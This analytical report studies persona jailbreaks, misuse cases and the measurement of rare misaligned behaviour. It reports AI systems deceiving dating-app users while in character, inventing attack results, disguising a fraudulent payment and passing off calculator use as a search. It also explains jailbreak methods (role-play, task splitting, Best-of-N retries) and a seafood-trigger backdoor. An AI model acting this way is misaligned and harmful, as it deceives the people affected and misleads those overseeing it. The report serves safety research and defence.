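| A probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last column compares the filters' costs with each other, not with the cost of running Claude. If the first design added about 24% to that cost, as Sharma and colleagues' practical version did, the latest would add less than 1%.

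The evidence that the latest design takes little compute is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. If it were as easy to break as the first design, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody got half-detailed answers to all eight questions in about 1,736 hours of testing the latest design. Nobody in the reward programme had done so against the third design either, but experts outside the programme then did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

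The probe also makes part of the judgement depend on the activations of the model playing the character. Characters change these activations, so a persona might mislead the probe in a way that it couldn't mislead a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. But the classifier only checks what the probe passes on, so it can't catch what the probe misses.

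According to NeuralTrust, another security company, Claude Opus 5 uses the same arrangement of probe and classifier against cyber misuse.

### What the filters leave out

A filter covers only the subjects its developer chose, and the tests of constitutional classifiers described above all concerned weapons. A filter for weapons would let through a character who writes racist propaganda or cons people out of their savings, leaving only the model's own training to prevent it. In 2023, Shah and colleagues' automated personas were already much better at eliciting bigotry than technical help.

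Extending the filters to more subjects means blocking more legitimate work. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, but security staff look for software flaws every day. Anthropic accepts that its cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For Opus 5, it lets all users search for flaws in source code but blocks searches in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

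Filters are also better suited to detecting harmful text than harmful plans. A recipe for a toxin is dangerous wherever it appears, but an agent may commit fraud using only polite emails and spreadsheet edits, as GPT-5.5 did when it disguised a payment for the fictional founder Marcus. To catch that, a filter would need information about what the investors had been told and who was entitled to the money. Sharma and colleagues tested chatbots on fixed questions and leave open how well classifiers would work in other settings.

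Filters and refusal training don't reliably protect a model whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users of such a model can switch off any accompanying filter and cheaply remove the refusals it learned in training. The developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded. Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better, because the model then never learns it, but the evidence is early. According to external estimates in the institute's report, the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, filters on closed models mainly delay unfiltered access to the same capabilities.

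### What a character can still unlock

A character prompt copied from a forum is unlikely to get usable instructions for a chemical weapon from a closed model with strong filters, such as Claude Fable 5. It is more likely to work on subjects the filters don't cover, such as scams and harassment, and in agent work where each action looks ordinary. A skilled attacker may still get past the filters, but will probably need to disguise the content as well as assign the model a role.

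In July 2026, two of the less protected closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped with weapons or cyberattacks in response to many combinations of known tricks, some of which included personas. An attacker can choose among models, so a refusal from Claude doesn't protect anyone if Grok will answer the same question equally well.

A user of an open-weight model doesn't need a character to get past refusals, since they can remove the refusals directly. They might still use a character to give the model a particular manner or a lasting set of aims, and no developer can stop them.

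## Whether misusers want an obedient tool or an autonomous character

A person who uses a persona to get past a model's safeguards may want an obedient tool or an autonomous character. An obedient tool does what the model would normally refuse to do, but takes its aims from the attacker. An autonomous character has harmful aims of its own and pursues them unprompted. Liu and colleagues used unrelated questions to distinguish a reckless character from mere compliance, and the same questions would also help distinguish an autonomous character from an obedient tool.

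In this section, an "autonomous" character is one that pursues its own aims. Security companies more often use the word for an agent that works for hours without supervision, but such an agent is still an obedient tool if it pursues its operator's aims.

### What each would offer

Suppose an extortionist wants to steal a company's customer records and demand money for them. The plan depends on taking the right records, keeping them intact and not alerting the company too early. A model playing a character that hates humanity might delete the records, boast about the theft or attack the extortionist's own computer.

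| | Obedient tool | Autonomous character |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The attacker chooses the target and when to stop | The character may choose other targets, including the attacker |
| Quality of work | Limited by the model's skill and by any loss from the jailbreak | The same limits, and the character may neglect work that doesn't serve its aims |
| Supervision | The attacker checks for mistakes | The attacker must also check for deception, unless any harm will do |
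| Deniability | A respectable role offers an innocent explanation | An openly villainous prompt offers none, but a character planted in someone else's agent may look like a malfunction |
| Detection | Each request can look ordinary | Open malice is easier for a filter or a victim to notice |

The argument that most criminals want a tool rests mainly on control. Fraud, extortion and espionage all require a particular result, and a character with its own aims can get in the way of it. It also makes supervision harder. Checking an agent's work is worthwhile when

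c < pL,

where c is the cost of the check, p is the chance that it catches a problem and L is the loss it then prevents. An autonomous character makes problems more likely, because it may do the wrong thing on purpose as well as by mistake, and it may hide what it has done. A DAN that lies to its own user may be entertaining in a chat, but it would be a serious liability in a theft.

The argument is weaker for people who don't need a particular result. A saboteur who plants a character in a rival's agent may be content with any damage it does. Someone who wants indiscriminate destruction loses little if the character picks a different victim, and a provocateur may want a villain because it is shocking. Long tasks are a less clear case, because an operator who can't give instructions at every step might want a character whose aims will keep it on course.

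### The security tester in GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on role-play. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

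Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play", but its two accounts differ on whether the user or the model played the role. In the full report, the human operators claimed to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter post, the operators told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. Both could be true, since the full report also mentions "established personas" in the prompts without describing them. Anthropic did not publish the prompts.

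The role was respectable in either case. A security tester looks for ways into a network with the owner's permission, and much of what Claude did would have been ordinary work if the permission had been real. The operators did not need a character that wished anyone harm. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so it is unclear how much the role contributed.

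Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that critics in the security field were sceptical of this figure. Even if the estimate is right, the operators still made the main decisions: they chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. According to the shorter post, they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

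These checks took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. A ten-minute check is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of saving four hours of work. The actual chance was probably much higher. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to verify everything, and a character with a motive to lie would have made that harder.

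### The roles in Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about three dozen operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, not counting attempts to copy Claude's abilities into other models. In eight of them, the operators clearly gave Claude a role.

| Role given to Claude | Who assigned it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
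| Intelligence analyst serving China's security apparatus | A local state security bureau in China | Daily briefings on dissidents |
| Senior analyst of public opinion for the Chinese government | A probable government contractor | Scoring news by political sensitivity |
| Arabic-speaking expert consultant | An operation to recruit informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Checking deceptive messages for dialect and psychology |
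| Hostile expert reviewer | A developer of anti-torpedo weapons | Criticising drafts of a proposal |
| Programmer, researcher and code reviewer | A guided-weapons group in Yemen | Writing and checking guidance software |
| A real political activist | An influence operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Talking to the activist's contacts |
| More than 4,700 people on dating apps | A China-based app studio | Keeping paying customers in conversation |
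| "Deadshot", with a mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood | An influence operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Writing briefs, testimony and profiles of targets |

Five of the eight roles are jobs, two are false identities for deceiving other people, and one is a named persona with a political mission. GTG-1002's security tester is a ninth role and a sixth job. As Anthropic describes them, none of the nine had aims that conflicted with its operator's. Several still count as misaligned characters because they did things Anthropic had forbidden, but they obeyed the people who created them.

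Some of the roles probably had little to do with evading safeguards. The weapons developer repeatedly had Claude play a hostile reviewer and criticise the proposal, then improved it in response. Honest users also assign roles like this to get better work from a model.

The dating apps show how harmful an obedient character can be. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more credit to keep chatting. The system prompt instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. It otherwise resembled the instructions for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes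 after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character.

In an Iranian malware operation, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions. In another case, Claude recognised a document as political defamation, and the operator negotiated more neutral wording to continue the project. A villainous persona would have drawn attention to the harmful purpose these operators were trying to hide.

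Criminals have other sources of deniability. Several groups used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared to come from the victims. In its section on biology, Anthropic notes that sophisticated users can conceal their purpose behind research that also has legitimate uses, and that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated user.

This count covers only the cases Anthropic chose as the most notable and novel, which it warns aren't typical. Anthropic can only see what people do with Claude, and its report may not mention every role they assigned. The report would also be unlikely to include someone who asked for a murderous AI and got a refusal. The cases are therefore better evidence about organised groups that got useful work from Claude than about everyone who tried to misuse it.

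### What Google and OpenAI report

Google describes "persona-driven jailbreaking" of its Gemini models by groups linked to China and North Korea that were looking for software vulnerabilities. The persona it mentions is again a cybersecurity expert. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, the Chinese-backed group APT31 used such personas to automate vulnerability analysis and plan tests against US targets.

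These groups seem to benefit from AI mainly by working more efficiently. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports productivity gains in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who fit AI into their existing ways of working, including a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. OpenAI's February 2026 update covers romance scams, fake legal services and influence campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several models at different stages. A model that replaces one worker in such an operation has to produce what the next stage needs, which favours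 an obedient model.

Malware is a similar case, because a working program is equally useful whatever character wrote it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. Anthropic found that orchestration, the ability to coordinate AI in an attack, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones, as technical skill once had.

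However, less skilled criminals might not notice if a character departed from their instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a person with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In the 2026 cases, some hackers gave Claude a general goal and left the details to it, often without understanding the network they had entered. They relied on the model's loyalty more than GTG-1002's operators did, because they were less able to check its work.

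### The trade in uncensored assistants

Sellers of criminal AI services also advertise obedience. WormGPT, the best-known brand, appeared on the underground site Hack Forums in June 2023 as an uncensored alternative to ChatGPT (Simonovich, 2025, *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*). It ran on GPT-J, an open model. Information Security Buzz gives its price as €60 to €100 a month, or up to €5,000 for a private installation.

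The original service closed, but other sellers adopted the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, examined two later versions. One passed messages to xAI's Grok with a system prompt that defined a character and told it to bypass Grok's safeguards. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the seller of this version had apparently not built a new model.

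According to CyberScoop, that character called itself an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise described its purpose in positive terms. It wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on command. The seller had used a persona to make a tool, and would presumably have had trouble keeping subscribers if the product had pursued its own aims.

The sellers of Xanthorox, another such service, presented it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial models. According to Information Security Buzz, some of WormGPT's other rivals probably don't work at all and exist to cheat would-be criminals. The market is therefore better evidence of what buyers hope to get than of what these services provide.

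### People who want the villain

ChaosGPT is the clearest case of someone deliberately building an autonomous villain. On 5 April 2023, its anonymous creator posted a video of an agent whose goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The agent was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model choose its own next steps, and it ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

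ChaosGPT's creator deliberately gave up supervision. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* describes how they switched on "continuous mode" despite a warning that the program might run forever or do things they would not normally authorise. The agent looked up nuclear weapons, tried unsuccessfully to recruit other AI tools and posted tweets. It made no progress towards its stated goals but succeeded as a provocation, and Know Your Meme records over 119,000 views of the video. The project is weak evidence about the danger of a similar agent today, because it ran on GPT-3.5, which was far less capable than current models.

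Even ChaosGPT was obedient in one sense, since it pursued goals that a person had typed in. But unlike GTG-1002, ChaosGPT's creator left the choice of victims and methods to the agent and apparently had no particular result in mind. This makes an autonomous villain attractive to someone who wants indiscriminate destruction. That person may also want no way to call the agent off. There are probably few such people, but a capable agent could let one of them do a lot of damage.

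Most of the early DAN users were playing, so they resemble ChaosGPT's creator more than GTG-1002. We can therefore learn little about what professional criminals want from the villain characters of 2023, or about what hobbyists will try from the professional cases.

Sabotage is the exception where an autonomous character would make the most sense, because the attacker doesn't have to live with the results. But the criminals in Anthropic's report who hijacked other people's AI systems wanted a tool. A Russian-speaking group injected instructions into an AI company's automated evaluation system and obtained access keys for models from several providers. The group then used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The report mentions no planted character in these attacks. Stealing a key is one action, so the attackers had no use for a persona that would persist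 after the theft.

Misusers came closest to creating a character with a mission in long tasks. The operator of the Deadshot persona wrote a "master doctrine file" that gave Claude the same political goal across hundreds of sessions, so the operator didn't have to explain it each time. The file worked much like an agent's identity file, but the operator still managed all five parts of the campaign, which included about 300 fake social media accounts and testimony written for delivery at the United Nations.

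The group that impersonated the activist also relied on stored instructions. Its shared agent had memory files containing approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. The agent could produce content without a person directing each session, but a committee still approved the output.

Russia-based developers went further and designed a drone swarm to kill without human approval. A small language model on each drone could select targets, including people, and trigger a detonation. The developers had tested parts of the system in simulation and on real circuit boards. They also trained its vision software to separate "enemy" from "friendly" targets and listed Russian systems as off-limits. They were willing to give up supervision during an attack but tried to set the drones' aims in advance.

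These cases suggest that people delegate long tasks by writing their own aims into the system. A persona may be a convenient way to do this, because a model can infer from a character how to act in situations its instructions don't cover. No threat report compares a mission persona with a plain list of instructions, so it is unclear how much Deadshot's name and character added.

### How much competence a jailbreak costs

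An attacker who wants good work also has to consider whether the jailbreak makes the model worse at the task. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (February 2024) found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks that overcame a model's safety training tended to reduce its abilities. In two experiments designed to isolate this effect, rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced a model's ability to answer them.

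The StrongREJECT judge, a language model, therefore assesses both willingness and ability. It records whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific the reply is, each from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) still uses this kind of rubric, in a version where the judge is instructed to choose the higher score when unsure. But a convincing and specific reply can still be wrong, and an attacker without expertise may not notice the error until, for example, the malware fails to run.

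*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) addresses this by using questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In one version, a system prompt makes Llama 3.1 70B refuse questions that it would otherwise answer. A jailbreak then gets past the refusal, and the study compares the model's accuracy with that of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

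Jailbroken accuracy counts only the replies in which the jailbreak got an answer, so a weak jailbreak isn't penalised twice. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The same formula gives taxes of about 57% and 34% on difficult science questions for the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4. The loss would be greater over a project with many steps.

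A persona leaves the request in plain language, so it may degrade the model's answers less than a disguise that the model has to decode. The evidence is mixed. The models that Su and colleagues trained to be evil lost little general knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues' joker and poet personas mostly produced replies without the harmful content requested. A respectable role such as a security tester probably degrades answers least, because playing it means doing the job as well as a professional would, whereas a villain's manner may interfere with the work.

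### Substitutes that need no character

A criminal can also avoid the jailbreak and use a model that doesn't refuse, such as an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A security specialist quoted in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) describes regular use of jailbroken local and open-weight models. The disadvantage is that the substitute may be less capable. If a leading model has accuracy A on the task, the substitute has accuracy B and the jailbreak tax is t, the jailbroken model is more accurate only when

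A(1 − t) > B, or t < 1 − B/A.

If a hypothetical guarded model is 80% accurate and a substitute is 70% accurate, jailbreaking the guarded model is worthwhile only if the jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost, is below 12.5%. Even then, some attempts will fail and the attacker risks a ban. As substitutes improve, attackers have less reason to trick a guarded model into playing any part.

Some users combine the two. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. If Claude would refuse a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Its developer wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, but a criminal could use the same arrangement, giving the harmless parts of a project to the best model and the rest to a permissive one.

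Others use a leading model to build systems that later run without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write most of a surveillance platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished platform uses a local model to write its reports on individuals. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the development work but not the platform.

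Someone who wants an autonomous villain could also run a local model, remove its refusals, write the character into its identity file and leave it running. No AI company would see the conversation, so the threat reports are a much better guide to how people misuse commercial models than to how many people are trying to build another ChaosGPT.

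## Rare inductions across millions of instances

People start millions of conversations with the same model every day, so something that almost never happens in one conversation can still happen often. Suppose that each of n sessions has the same chance p of putting the model into a misaligned character, and that the sessions are independent. The expected number of inductions is then np and, as with repeated attempts at a jailbreak, the chance of at least one is

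1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each session has a one-in-a-million chance of inducing a misaligned character, the expected number of inductions across 10 million sessions is 10, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. A tester who ran 1,000 similar sessions would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

The expected number of harmful answers and the chance of at least one can differ a lot when the expected number is close to 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This averages one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

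Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misalignment could cause a lot of harm if a billion people used ChatGPT every month. If each user faced that chance every month, a million people would encounter the misalignment monthly.

An attacker who raises p needs far fewer sessions. If p is 1 in 10, attacking 100 chosen targets gives the same 10 expected inductions as 10 million ordinary sessions, and 22 targets are enough for a 90% chance of at least one. A p that high is realistic for some older models. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, although participants were trying to cause particular actions, not to induce characters.

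A developer could easily overlook such an attack. Adding 100 attacked sessions to the 10 million ordinary ones would raise the overall rate only from one to two inductions per million.

### Repeated attempts on one target

An attacker can also make all n attempts on a single model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each harmful request up to 10,000 times, each time with different random capitals, scrambled letters and typos, until the model gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 altered attempts and 78% within 10,000. Sonnet is now an old model, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is still informative.

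As with the prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than a single average p would suggest. If every request had the 0.5% chance of success per attempt that the 41% implies, 10,000 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, but they failed on 22%.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth with a power law,

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. If it doesn't, forecasts far beyond the measured range are less trustworthy.

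Attackers also succeed more often when they vary their attempts. On GPT-4o, 500 altered attempts succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the share from sending the plain request 500 times. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. As a check, it recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by N. The result falls from 1 toward 0 as more of the replies repeat.

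Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had worked once produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. An attacker who wants one forbidden answer can stop after the first success, but someone who wants a lasting character can't rely on the same prompt working again.

Hughes and colleagues counted harmful answers, so their results don't show whether repetition can also make a model adopt a character.

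### Instances that fail together

Sessions with the same model are not really independent. They share its weights and often a system prompt, and many read the same web pages. The expected number of inductions is still np when sessions depend on one another, but the formula for the chance of at least one no longer holds.

Suppose two hypothetical deployments each have 10 million sessions a day and an average induction probability, p, of one in a million per session. In the first, the sessions are independent, so there are about 10 inductions a day, usually between 4 and 17. In the second, inductions happen only when a shared trigger appears, which is on one day in 1,000. The trigger then affects one session in 1,000, causing about 10,000 inductions that day. A month of testing would have only a 3% chance of including such a day.

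A model's weights can contain a trigger. Evans told Qureshi about a model trained on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The model behaved normally until someone mentioned the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. If a developer released such a model, the trigger would work in every copy, and a safety test that never mentioned the sea would miss it.

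Dependence between instances also makes a second instance a weaker check on the first. If two checkers each miss 1% of bad actions independently, only 0.01% of bad actions get past both. If the checkers are copies of one model and always fail on the same cases, 1% get past both.

A shared web page or a text that agents pass to one another could also affect many sessions at once. An attacker gains more from a shared source than from a higher p in one session, because a single change to the source can reach everyone who depends on it.

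### Grok as "MechaHitler"

In one observed case, the same persona appeared across a deployment of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, for 16 hours, an update to code that runs before the language model made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the model itself.

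xAI then removed parts of the instructions in turn to find which ones were responsible. It named three, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of the post it was answering and reflect it in the reply. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

These lines describe a personality without mentioning Hitler. If xAI is right, the extremist content came from users' posts, and the instructions led Grok to match it. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful text affected Gemini much more when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue.

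The explanation is based on xAI's own tests, and the company had also made other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that a new system prompt included instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. Under either explanation, the cause was instructions shared by many of Grok's replies, so one change could affect them all.

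Grok had already shown a similar weakness in May 2025, when it denied the Holocaust and repeatedly made false claims to users about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Someone who can edit a shared system prompt can change the model's behavior in many sessions at once, without attacking each one separately.

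The MechaHitler name also came back through web searches. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so it looked online when users asked what its surname was. In a later post, Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that these searches had picked up the viral MechaHitler meme. Users who had no contact with one another could get the same answer because Grok found the same material. xAI changed the prompt again to stop this.

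Nobody can estimate p from this episode without a count of the affected replies. The persona was also conspicuous, which helped people notice it within hours. A character that only subtly biased its advice about money or politics could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites the episode in arguing that rare misalignment may surface only after release and then spread between instances.

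### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Direct testing is a poor way to find very rare behaviour. To be 95% confident that the chance of an induction per session is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million independent sessions with no inductions. Even then, the result applies only to sessions like those tested.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures in deployment from much smaller tests. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when it answers once. A query that doesn't elicit the behaviour in one test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and that probability is much more informative to a tester than a single refusal.

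Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of n queries to define three kinds of risk. Worst-query risk is the largest of the probabilities. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

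The three can differ greatly, as two made-up sets of 10,000 queries show.

| Measure | Every query has a 0.01% chance | One query has a 63% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency, with a 50% threshold | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

A developer could fix the second set by blocking one query. In the first set there is no particularly dangerous query to block.

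To forecast these risks, Jones and colleagues need to know how large the highest elicitation probabilities become as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the top end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which after a transformation of the probabilities implies

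−log p(n) = Cn^(−k).

Only one query in n has an elicitation probability above p(n), and C and k are constants. They estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that the highest success probability of any query is about 1 in 10⁶ among 100 queries and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query would then succeed about 1 time in 460 and 1 time in 60, respectively. A test of 1,000 queries, each answered once, would almost certainly have produced no successes.

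### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two models' pre-trained versions.

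Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for safety, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

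The forecasts spanned up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. That is still well short of real use. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, notes that a model might process billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not check it.

Most of the tests measured the chance that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

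In another experiment, closer to personas, Jones and colleagues had Claude write 100,000 system prompts that gave the model various jobs and personalities. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

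This experiment used personalities as inputs and measured which of two answers the model chose. Jones and colleagues did not measure whether the model adopted a misaligned character that influenced its other behaviour. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

The method assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. It could therefore forecast how often harmful characters arise by accident if users keep behaving as they do now. If an attacker studies the model and finds a prompt that raises p to 1 in 10, the forecast won't account for it, because the test queries contain no prompts like it.

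### Other ways to measure rare behaviour

Estimating the elicitation probability of even one query can require many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, a tester who draws 500 answers has about a 5% chance of seeing one. Angell and colleagues get a usable estimate from the same number of samples by drawing them from an altered version of the model.

They first steer the model's activations so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer x by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's, so an answer that the steering made much more likely counts for much less:

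estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) P(x)/Q(x).

Here k is the number of samples, h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and Q(x) is the altered model's. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely than the altered model to write each of them, the estimate is 50/(500 × 1,000), or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When limited to their most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests at least once and Qwen answered 64%. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate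 for one wording is weak evidence about another.

Besides harmful answers, Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy and hallucination. Both can be character traits, but the researchers did not test whether they belonged to a coherent character. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour using only the model's replies. Its program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, and generates variations whose replies are at least as extreme. It repeats this until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If three rounds each keep the top tenth and 20% of the last group shows the behaviour, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

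Eshra and colleagues measured very long replies and repetitive ones, including long replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that selects tokens, not from real users, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Someone could adapt the method to personas by scoring how far each reply departs from the Assistant, but the resulting probability would apply only to those artificial prompts.

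### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will give bad replies. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write it again. Graders then count the bad replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

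The detailed results that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* are more mixed. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8.

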